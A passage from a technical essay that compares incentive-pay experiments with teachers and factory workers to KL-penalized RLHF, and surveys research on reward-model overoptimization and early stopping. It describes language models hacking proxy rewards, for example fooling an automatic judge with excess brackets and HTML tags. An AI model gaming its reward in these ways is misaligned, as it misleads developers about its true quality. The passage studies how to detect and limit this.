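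Earlier studies had mostly found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because employers in those studies could usually see the quality of the work, even if they did not pay for it. In Edward Lazear's study of piece rates for fitting windscreens, for example, workers had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. Hossain and List also found no loss when they tested an output bonus in one of the Fujian factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe. Workers who expect a manager to notice careless work have a reason to take care, whatever the contract rewards. Quality is therefore most at risk in work that the employer cannot see, which is only part of the work that the contract leaves out.

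### Unrewarded subjects in India and Kenya

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. For two years, teachers in a random 200 of them could earn a bonus if their pupils improved in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's pay. One teacher usually taught a class all its subjects, so teachers could easily have taken time from science and social studies, which earned no bonus.

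Researchers usually report such results in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to ahead of about 54% of the others. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu, as well as 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies. The gains in the rewarded subjects were about as large on new questions as on repeated ones, so they did not come from drilling old test papers.

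Muralidharan and Sundararaman then examined why pupils had also gained in science and social studies. After they accounted for each pupil's progress in mathematics and Telugu, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to the other two subjects. Pupils apparently learned more in other lessons because they could read and calculate better, not because teachers had changed how they taught science.

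The subjects therefore behaved as complements, and in the multitask model this makes the best piece rate higher. If we define each task as the learning that the teacher produces in a subject, better reading makes learning in science easier to produce, so the cross term C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises. If we define the tasks as hours of teaching, an hour spent on reading is more valuable because it also helps with science, which raises B₁ and therefore the best rate.

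The teachers also had room to work harder. An earlier survey had found a quarter of India's primary teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The bonus did not improve attendance, but teachers in the bonus schools reported setting more homework and giving more practice tests, and 16% of them said they had taught extra classes outside school hours, against 5% elsewhere. Teachers who add hours do not have to teach less science. Muralidharan and Sundararaman credit the economist Derek Neal with the point that incentive pay is more likely to help where people would otherwise make little effort, because the extra effort can outweigh any distortion in how they use it.

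*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya, where teachers missed about a fifth of their working days. In 50 of the schools, chosen at random, a Dutch charity offered teachers prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary, if their school did well in the district exams. The prize formula gave very low marks to pupils who missed an exam, so that schools would not gain by pushing weak pupils out.

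By the second year, schools in the programme were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula. About two-thirds of this lead came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exams. On a separate exam with no link to the prizes, the two groups of schools scored almost the same. Teachers in the programme ran more exam-preparation sessions, but they did not attend school more often or set more homework.

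The Kenyan result looks more like the problem Baker described, in which a measure rewards something of little value, here more pupils taking the exam. It was not a case of diverted effort, because Glewwe and colleagues found no harm to any broader measure of learning. They also warn that their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain in learning. They suggest several possible reasons for the contrast with India, including differences in teacher training and in the tests. Another is that the Kenyan prizes depended on the whole school's results, which gives each teacher a weaker incentive. The Indian experiment gives this last explanation some support. After two years, bonuses based on a teacher's own pupils had raised scores in the rewarded subjects by 0.28 standard deviations, and bonuses based on the school's average had raised them by 0.15.

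### Love of learning

The critics of test-based pay whom Holmstrom and Milgrom described worried about curiosity and creative thinking, which a science exam does not measure. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, tried to measure such things directly in an 18-month experiment with 234 private schools in Pakistan. Some schools gave every teacher a 5% raise. Others gave raises from zero to 10%, based in some schools on pupils' test results and in others on a rating by the teacher's manager, usually the head or deputy head. All three schemes cost the same. Andrabi and Brown tested the pupils, asked them about their inquisitiveness, ethical behaviour and love of learning, and recorded 6,800 hours of lessons.

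Performance pay raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, whether it depended on test results or on managers' ratings. But when pay depended on test results, pupils reported less love of learning and were more likely to want to change schools. Their teachers spent five times as much class time on test preparation and yelled at pupils more. When pay depended on managers' ratings, pupils' social and emotional development improved slightly.

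These results support the critics' fears about test-based pay, but they do not show that a flat salary is best. Whether the flat raise did better than test-based pay depends on how a school weighs love of learning against a difference of 0.09 standard deviations in test scores. Pay based on managers' ratings did better than the flat raise on both measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for flat pay is strongest when the employer has no usable evidence about the neglected work, but a manager who visits classrooms has some evidence about that work.

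How well such ratings work depends on the managers who give them. Andrabi and Brown could not detect any benefit from ratings by the worst fifth of managers. Some managers had set their teachers goals about test scores before they knew which pay scheme their school would get. Where ratings then determined pay, students' social and emotional development was worse when managers had emphasized those goals more, much as it was under test-based pay.

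A government experiment in Pakistan's Punjab province found a similar contrast among officials who advise farmers. *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, which covers 131 sub-districts, reports that bonuses tied to digital records of activity mainly led officials to visit the same farmers repeatedly. When supervisors awarded the bonuses and were themselves lightly overseen, the officials scheduled more training sessions for farmers.

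### Taking a bonus away

Advice to weaken incentives often conflates the claim that strong incentive pay lowers unmeasured quality with the claim that weakening the incentive restores it. The two claims are equivalent in the multitask model because the agent chooses effort afresh whenever the piece rate changes. In a real school, weakening the incentive might not restore quality. After ten years of test-based pay, teachers may have lost the habit of leading discussions, and those who most disliked drilling may have left.

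Evidence from the flat-wage workers in Fujian and the teachers in Pakistan whose pay depended on test results supports the first claim but is less informative about the second. The Pakistani schools with a flat raise show what happens when a school never introduces test-based pay, which may differ from what happens when a school abolishes it.

Two of the experiments followed people after a bonus ended. Half of the Fujian workers had the bonus first and lost it the next day. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between these workers' defect rates before and after the bonus, as we would expect if quality recovers. But the data may have been too noisy to reveal a small difference, and one day is too short for a bonus to change anyone's habits. In Kenya, the prize schools lost their lead on the prize formula in the year after the prizes stopped, and their exam attendance fell back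 to the level of the other schools. The prizes had done no detectable harm to other learning, so there was no loss to recover from. None of these experiments withdrew a long-standing incentive and then tracked the work it had crowded out, so the second claim remains largely untested.

Even the first claim depends on the job. The experiments suggest a trade-off between speed and care when workers pack clocks, at least on an hourly wage, and between test results and love of learning in Pakistani schools. In Andhra Pradesh, however, better reading helped pupils with science. The case for weak incentives in any other setting therefore needs evidence from that setting on how stronger rewards affect unrewarded work.

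## How a KL penalty acts like a cost of effort

The experiments in factories and schools varied how strongly pay depended on a measure. A developer might try to do the same to a language model by dividing every reward by ten. If training only maximizes the average proxy reward, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and the division does not change which response that is, though it may slow training down. A worker responds to a lower piece rate because they weigh pay against something else, such as rest. In training, the KL penalty can be what the reward is weighed against.

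### The pay contract in training terms

A developer who uses the penalty trains a policy π to maximize

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where E[r] is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses and π₀ is the reference policy. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

with the sum running over every possible response y to a prompt. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it is largest when the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Dividing the whole objective by β does not change which policy maximizes it, so training also maximizes

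(1/β)·E[r] − KL(π‖π₀)

Leaving risk aside, an employee on a linear contract maximizes the average of αx + s, minus the private cost C(t). The two expressions match term by term:

| Pay contract | Training with a KL penalty |
|---|---|
| Efforts t | Probabilities of the possible responses |
| Measured output x | Proxy reward r |
| Piece rate α | 1/β |
| Private cost of effort C(t) | KL divergence from the reference policy |
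| Work done on a flat salary | Reference policy |
| Fixed salary s | A constant added to every reward |
| Principal's benefit B(t) | Expected true value |
| Risk premium | No counterpart |

A large β is therefore a weak incentive. As 1/β falls to zero, the policy approaches the reference, much as a teacher on a flat salary teaches what they would have taught anyway. Adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour, and neither does a fixed salary once the employee has taken the job.

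### The best policy under a penalty

To find the best policy, suppose we move a sliver of probability from response A to response B. Per unit of probability, the reward term rises by (r(B) − r(A))/β, and the KL term rises by log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − log(π(A)/π₀(A)). At the best policy no such move brings a gain, so these two amounts are equal. The teacher in the pay model stops at the same kind of point, where one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns. Rearranging gives

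π(B)/π(A) = (π₀(B)/π₀(A))·exp((r(B) − r(A))/β)

and, because the probabilities must add up to one,

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is whatever number makes them do so. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, and remarks that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

The formula reproduces the figures in Wang and colleagues' example of slanted and neutral answers. A neutral answer that the reference policy gives 10% of the time rises to 23% if its reward exceeds the slanted answer's by β, and to 69% if the gap is 3β. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. But a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however well it scores, like a task the employee could not do at any wage.

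Developers cannot compute this policy directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every response the model could write. Training only approximates it, so a trained policy may fall short of the optimum for its β, whereas an employee in the pay model always chooses the optimal effort for the contract.

### When a weaker incentive raises true value

Suppose the developer raises 1/β slightly. In the formula, each response gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below the current average. Expected true value then changes at the rate

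Σ π(y)·v(y)·(r(y) − E[r]) = Cov(v, r)

where v(y) is the true value of response y. Cov(v, r) is the covariance of true value and proxy reward among the responses that the current policy gives. It is positive if responses with above-average scores also tend to have above-average value. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, states the same identity for a shifting mix of prompts and a fixed way of answering them. If we put r in place of v, the covariance becomes the variance of r, which is never negative, so the average proxy reward cannot fall as the incentive gets stronger.

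Weakening the incentive raises true value where Cov(v, r) has turned negative and lowers it where the covariance is still positive. Some training is therefore better than none whenever the proxy and the true value covary positively under the reference policy. In the kitchen example, even the smallest bonus drew the builder entirely away from care. But a small incentive changes a policy under a KL penalty only a little, because KL divergence rises smoothly with distance from the reference policy.

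A model with three possible responses shows how the sign can change. The reference policy gives a plain response with probability 0.60, a good one with probability 0.39 and a hacked one with probability 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and −2.

| 1/β | Plain | Good | Hacked | Average proxy reward | Expected true value | Cov(v, r) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
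| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.44 | −0.27 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.56 | −0.74 | −0.73 | 2.31 |

At first, stronger pressure mostly replaces plain responses with good ones. As pressure increases further, few plain responses remain, and hacked responses increasingly replace good ones. True value peaks at 1/β ≈ 1.27. Weakening the incentive from 1/β = 4 to 2 would therefore raise true value a great deal, while weakening it from 1.25 to 0.5 would lower it.

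Among the reference policy's own responses, the correlation between proxy reward and true value in this example is 0.72, so a developer who checked the proxy before training would probably think it rather good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains that optimization leads to unusual behaviour, where the correlation that made the proxy useful no longer holds. In its simulation of road traffic, for example, the policy that exploited the reward stopped indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

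*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four patterns in true value as the incentive gets stronger. True value can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout. The paper calls the peak in the second pattern the hacking threshold. Its theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded true value, which seems too broad. If true value rose, fell and rose again as the proxy reward increased, a stronger incentive could move the policy through all three stages, producing two turning points. The claim is safer where true value has a single peak as the proxy reward rises.

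The covariance also has a close relative in the multitask model. Write v = r + u, where u is everything the proxy omits or gets wrong. Then

Cov(v, r) = Var(r) + Cov(u, r)

Var(r) is the gain in what the proxy measures, and Cov(u, r) is the accompanying change in everything else. The qualities behave like complements if high-scoring responses tend to be better in unscored ways too, and like substitutes if they tend to be worse. With substitutes, true value falls once the unscored loss exceeds the scored gain. However, a negative Cov(u, r) might reflect a neglected quality, such as honesty declining as answers get longer, or an exploited error, such as the reward model overrating nonsense. The identity doesn't distinguish between the two, although the economic argument is mainly about neglect.

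The formula applies to each prompt separately, but a developer typically sets one β for all of them. The penalty may then be too weak where the reward model is wrong and stronger than necessary where it is right. In *GARDO*, a paper on image generation, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that only samples with misleading rewards need a penalty, and that a uniform one slows learning because the reference policy is usually not very good. Their method penalizes roughly the tenth of samples whose scores look most suspicious when compared with other reward models' scores.

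Such targeting could raise the true value considerably in the three-response example. If the developer could rule out the hacked response, an incentive of 4 would yield a true value of 0.97, compared with a maximum of 0.54 under a uniform penalty. A selective penalty is more like a rule against one activity than a low piece rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers can use such rules in place of incentive pay, and do so extensively when performance is hard to assess.

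### Why a noisy reward may need no weakening

An imperfect proxy does not always lead to overoptimization. Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses, true value and proxy reward are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average true value of responses with a given proxy reward lies on a straight line. Weighting a bell curve by exp(r/β) moves it to the right without changing its width, and the straight line stays where it was. The covariance therefore keeps its original value at every incentive strength, and

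expected true value = (value under the reference policy) + Cov(v, r)/β

If the covariance starts out positive, true value keeps rising as β falls. If it starts out negative, any training against the proxy lowers true value. True value doesn't peak at an intermediate β in either case, so weakening the incentive never gets the most true value from a useful proxy.

For example, suppose the proxy equals true value plus an independent error that varies as widely as true value does. Half of every gain in proxy reward is then a gain in true value, however strongly the developer optimizes the proxy. With more optimization, the proxy increasingly overstates the model's quality and would badly mislead anyone who took it literally, but the model keeps improving.

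Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result. If true value has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, then true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail when extreme errors are more common. They also used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 passages written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normally distributed.

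This is weak evidence that such a reward model is safe to optimize. A bell curve of scores does not show that true value varies linearly with those scores, and Kwa and colleagues think that error and true value are probably not independent. The linear relation also has to hold in the far tail, where a sample of ordinary responses has almost no data. In the three-response example, the hacked response is one in a hundred of the reference policy's outputs, and it accounts for the whole decline.

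The case where reward is normally distributed may also explain a pattern in RLHF training. In that case, the best policy's KL divergence is Var(r)/(2β²), so the gain in average reward equals the standard deviation of r times the square root of twice the KL divergence. Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL divergence throughout training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, list this as something their theory does not yet explain. The normal case produces this relationship exactly for the best policy at each β, so it is a plausible explanation if training passes close to those policies.

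### Economic models with a KL cost

Some economists have used the same kind of cost to model people. In most textbook models, an agent chooses a level of effort, which determines the odds of each outcome. In the newer models, the agent chooses the odds directly, and the cost rises as they move further from some baseline. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) traces a general version to George Georgiadis, Doron Ravid and Balázs Szentes, who require only that the cost be smooth and convex, so that each further step away from the lowest-cost choice adds more to the cost than the last. KL divergence has this property too.

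*Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hebert, 2018) applies a divergence cost to finance, with mortgage lending as the recurring example. Someone who sells investors a claim on future returns may then take too little care or too much risk, and Hebert finds that the variance of the claim's payoff summarizes the loss from both. This fits the formula for the best policy, in which a payment that is the same for every outcome cancels out and only differences between payments change behaviour. Among claims with the same average payoff, and with losses limited to what was invested, debt has the lowest variance and therefore causes the smallest loss. In Mattsson and Weibull's *An analytically solvable principal-agent model* (2023), the agent may also choose any probability distribution over outcomes. They solve for the best contract explicitly and find that it is again debt if the agent is risk-neutral.

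A borrower who has repaid a debt keeps every further dollar, which is as strong an incentive for good outcomes as a contract can offer. A KL cost therefore doesn't lead to weak incentives by itself. In Hebert's model and in Mattsson and Weibull's, payments depend on the outcome itself, so neither includes a faulty proxy. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* includes part of this problem by having the principal base payments only on a signal of the outcome. These models support using KL divergence as a cost of effort, but the argument for weak incentives still has to rest on the difference between the proxy and the true value.

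### A cost that nobody has to cover

In all of these economic models, the agent's cost is a real loss, which the employer has to cover in salary because the agent could otherwise take another job. A policy in reward learning needs no such compensation, and it is no more expensive to run when it is far from its reference than when it is close. KL distance is therefore not itself a loss to the designer, and matters only through its effect on true value.

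This changes how weak the incentive should be. Suppose that KL divergence were a real cost in the same units as true value, so that the designer wanted to maximize E[v] − KL(π‖π₀). KL divergence rises with 1/β at the rate Var(r)/β, so the best incentive strength would satisfy

1/β = Cov(v, r)/Var(r)

For the three responses, this equation gives about 0.55, less than half of the 1.27 that maximizes true value alone. With independent errors as large as true value, it gives 0.5, whereas maximizing true value alone would require no weakening. The equation has the same form as Baker's formula for distorted measures, with the correlation between true value and proxy reward in place of the cosine of the angle. Part of the economists' reason for keeping incentives weak therefore comes from a cost that a designer does not bear.

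The worked example of the pay model depends entirely on that cost. The principal's benefit was 2 at every piece rate from 0 to 1, and flat pay was best only because it kept the agent's cost lowest. A principal who did not have to cover that cost would raise the rate above 1. At a rate of 2, the agent would still do none of the unmeasured task but more of the measured one, and the benefit would rise from 2 to 3. The kitchen example does not depend on the agent's cost, since a rushed kitchen is worthless however the builder feels about the work. So the argument carries over to training only where stronger incentives lower the principal's benefit itself.

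Training also has no risk premium, so random noise in the score is no reason to weaken the incentive. The best policy depends only on the average reward for each response, and random variation between scorings averages out. If the reward model consistently overrates a response, however, that response's average reward rises and training shifts probability towards it.

KL divergence also penalizes rarity, whereas effort costs usually reflect difficulty. A policy that always gives response y incurs a penalty of log(1/π₀(y)), which is 0.94 for the good response and 4.61 for the hacked one. Leaking the test answers probably took the teacher in Greenville less effort than teaching the material. The hacked response incurs the larger penalty only because the reference policy seldom gives it. If the reference policy gave both responses equally often, the penalty would not favour the good one. Because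 the protection depends on what the reference policy already does, the engineers' rationale fits the penalty better than an explanation based on workers' dislike of effort.

### A Bayesian account of the same formula

Korbak, Perez and Buckley derive the penalty without an agent or a cost. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the strength of the new evidence for it, then rescales the results to add up to one. The formula for the best policy has the same structure, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. For example, the hacked response starts out 60 times less likely than the plain one. At 1/β = 1.25, its higher reward multiplies its relative probability by about 12, which leaves it about five times less likely.

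The equivalence is exact because the penalized objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this updated distribution. Maximizing the objective therefore means matching the distribution as closely as possible. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for agents that take a series of actions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as specifying the log likelihood, with a strong penalty producing only a modest update. On this account, doubling 1/β means counting the same evidence twice, and overoptimization means giving too much weight to faulty evidence.

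The two accounts seem to disagree about whether to keep the penalty when the reward is perfect. If the proxy equals true value, the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative, so the economic translation gives a designer no reason to keep the penalty. Korbak and colleagues would keep it because, without it, the best policy gives only the top-scoring response. They argue that nobody would want this from a language model, even if that response were truly the best. They also note that training methods which match a target distribution without maximizing a reward achieve comparable results, whereas maximizing reward without a penalty leads to repetitive, less fluent text. They conclude that RLHF with a penalty seems to succeed because it moves the policy towards the updated distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

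An economist could reply that a designer who wants variety does not have a perfect reward, because variety is a property of the whole policy and no score for single responses can measure it. The reference policy already produces varied responses, and optimizing the score harder reduces that variety. This closely resembles the multitask argument, with variety as the unmeasured task, and may be that argument's most natural application in language-model training. It would justify some penalty even where the reward model scores every individual response correctly.

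Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on settings such as β. But the covariance identity suggests strengthening the incentive until the covariance of true value and proxy reward reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues use a similar idea in HedgeTune, a procedure for methods that choose among a model's sampled answers without retraining it. Any such rule requires someone to judge the true value of a sample of responses, including enough of the rare, high-scoring ones that determine the sign of the covariance.

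## Early stopping

Early stopping shortens training but leaves the reward unchanged. The pay model has no direct equivalent, because its agent immediately chooses the best effort levels for the contract, whereas a language model changes gradually. Teachers who have had only one term to adapt to a test bonus are a closer comparison, because they face the full incentive but have not yet found every way to earn it.

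### When stopping equals a penalty

Suppose the policy is a table in which each possible response has its own adjustable number, or logit, and a response becomes more likely as its logit rises. Natural-gradient training measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. In this setting, each logit rises at a rate equal to the response's proxy reward. By time t, the logit of response y has risen by t·r(y), so

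π_t(y) = π₀(y)·exp(t·r(y))/Z

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with t in place of 1/β. Stopping at time t gives the same policy as a penalty with β = 1/t, so training twice as long has the same effect as halving β. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives the discrete version, in which each step multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

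Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the equivalence for tasks with many successive decisions. In these tasks, the penalty weights the KL divergence in each situation by how often the policy reaches that situation. They also show that training, if never stopped, approaches the policy closest to the starting policy among all those with the highest possible reward.

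The match with a KL penalty does not hold for ordinary gradients, which change a response's logit at the rate π(y)·(r(y) − E[r]). The logit of a response that the policy rarely gives therefore changes little at first, even if its reward is high. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that, as a result, ordinary training does not preserve the ratio between the probabilities of two responses with the same reward, while natural-gradient training and a KL penalty do.

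In the three-response example, where the starting policy gives the hacked response one time in a hundred, natural-gradient training never raises true value above the 0.54 that the best penalty achieves. With ordinary gradients, the policy learns to give the good response almost every time before the hacked one becomes common. True value reaches about 0.99 before it collapses, so stopping at the right time would be far better than using a penalty. But ordinary gradients favour responses that are already common, so they would also speed up a hack that the starting policy gave more often than the good response.

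Real language models fit neither case exactly, because changing one response also changes others. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how closely early stopping resembles a penalty in practice.

### How true value rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

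They optimized either by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most experiments, or by best-of-n sampling, which selects the answer with the highest proxy score from n answers written by the language model. For example, one prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Its top answer among 100 was about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Its top answer among 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge.

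Averages over many prompts were much smoother. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold score. The fitted curves were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues write them as α and β, but this β is not the penalty coefficient.) Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

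| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance d where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(a/b − 1) | b·exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time. The second curve then implies that a run stopped at half the ideal length would keep about 85% of the best possible gain, and a run 1.5 times the ideal length would keep about 89%. A developer therefore doesn't need perfect timing, but a run about 2.7 times the ideal length would lose the whole gain.

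Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so true value peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from training, but its true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, because independent, normally distributed errors could not make true value fall.

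They also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made a run level off sooner, at about the gold score that an unpenalized run had at the same distance from the initial policy. The penalty thus acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

Penalized runs had higher proxy scores at the same KL divergence, however, so the policies were not identical. This makes sense if stopped runs fall short of the penalized optimum, which has the highest possible proxy reward at its KL divergence. The extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also discouraged large moves away from recent versions of the policy, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

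### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the language model on pairs of answers that people have compared, making the preferred answer relatively more likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods still overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven settings of beta. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

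As the models moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, the largest models often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fit the results well, but a quadratic in d, like their best-of-n curve, fit about equally well. The smallest models overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

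These algorithms never score new answers, so the policy cannot be finding errors in a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues blame the comparisons, which cover so few of the possible answers. Suppose there are three answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's training loss is then equally low for a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B and for one that always gives C, which nobody has rated.

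The experiments also show that a developer can learn little from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy in ranking the preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

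In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the possible gain depends on the smaller of the KL divergence that the developer allows and the logarithm of the amount of data. Each tenfold increase in comparisons would therefore justify raising the KL divergence by at most about 2.3. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted the gold scores almost as well as the theory did. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, so the advice on when to stop still needs to be tested in training.

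A developer can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted from their curve that covering the same distance in k rounds would add b·d·log k to the gold score, so each round would help less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations with a gold model, where overoptimization shrank from round to round but progress began to level off after three. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimization.

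Policies at the same distance from the starting policy can differ in true value. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested a method that periodically makes the current policy the new reference. In theory, several rounds of this should produce the same policy as one round with a smaller beta. In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way achieved better gold scores for its distance than with any fixed beta. This gain required training past the point where the proxy reward levelled off, because only then did the reward model become more accurate on the policy's answers.

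### Finding the peak

The proxy reward cannot show when to stop training, because it normally rises before and after the peak in true performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for accuracy but also for searching often, citing sources and following a format. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

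Separate evaluations can reveal such a decline. *EvalStop* (2026) simulates a service that runs many training jobs and stops those whose evaluation scores suggest overoptimization. Of the runs it stopped, 98% were hacking their reward, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. Simpler rules, which stopped at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off, either halted far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many bad ones. Real training may be less tidy than the simulation.

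Other researchers look for warning signs of reward hacking that don't require measuring true value. In one experiment in *Gradient Regularization*, a model learned to fool an automatic judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags, and the gradient grew larger as this began. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting models did better than those trained with a KL penalty. Developers still have to check such signs against true value somewhere, because the next kind of hacking might not trigger them.

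A developer who stops at the first decline can stop too early, even with an accurate measure. In some of Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the gold score fell or stayed flat as n increased, then rose suddenly.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

A developer who cannot observe true value has to assume something about how wrong the proxy might be. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, assume a maximum angle between the proxy reward and the true reward and derive a stopping rule from it.

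A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and training moves the point as far as it can in the proxy's direction. At first the point moves in a straight line, and true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the point reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and true reward may then fall.

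Let φ be the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy, and θ the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The true reward could then be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of travel. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the next step might lower true reward. This happens when

cos φ < sin θ

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a share of what an unobstructed step would gain, so the developer can calculate it without seeing the true reward. Training should stop once this share falls below 50% if θ is 30 degrees, or below 87% if θ is 60 degrees.

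If the gain per unit of distance shrinks throughout training, this rule stops at the point on the path with the highest worst-case true reward across all reward functions within the angle θ. Otherwise, the rule still prevents a decline but may miss the best stopping point.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid or avoiding a cliff. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every decline, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any permitted true reward would fall, even though most would still be rising. In the four-fifths of cases without a decline, any reward lost by stopping early brought no benefit.

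The protection also depends on choosing θ correctly. If the real angle is larger than the chosen θ, the outcome can be as bad as with unrestricted optimization. In the three-response example, proxy reward and true value have a correlation of 0.72 under the reference policy, which corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues' angle, which weights every response equally however rare, is 131 degrees. A developer who estimated θ from ordinary answers would therefore set it far too low.

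### Stopping as a weak incentive

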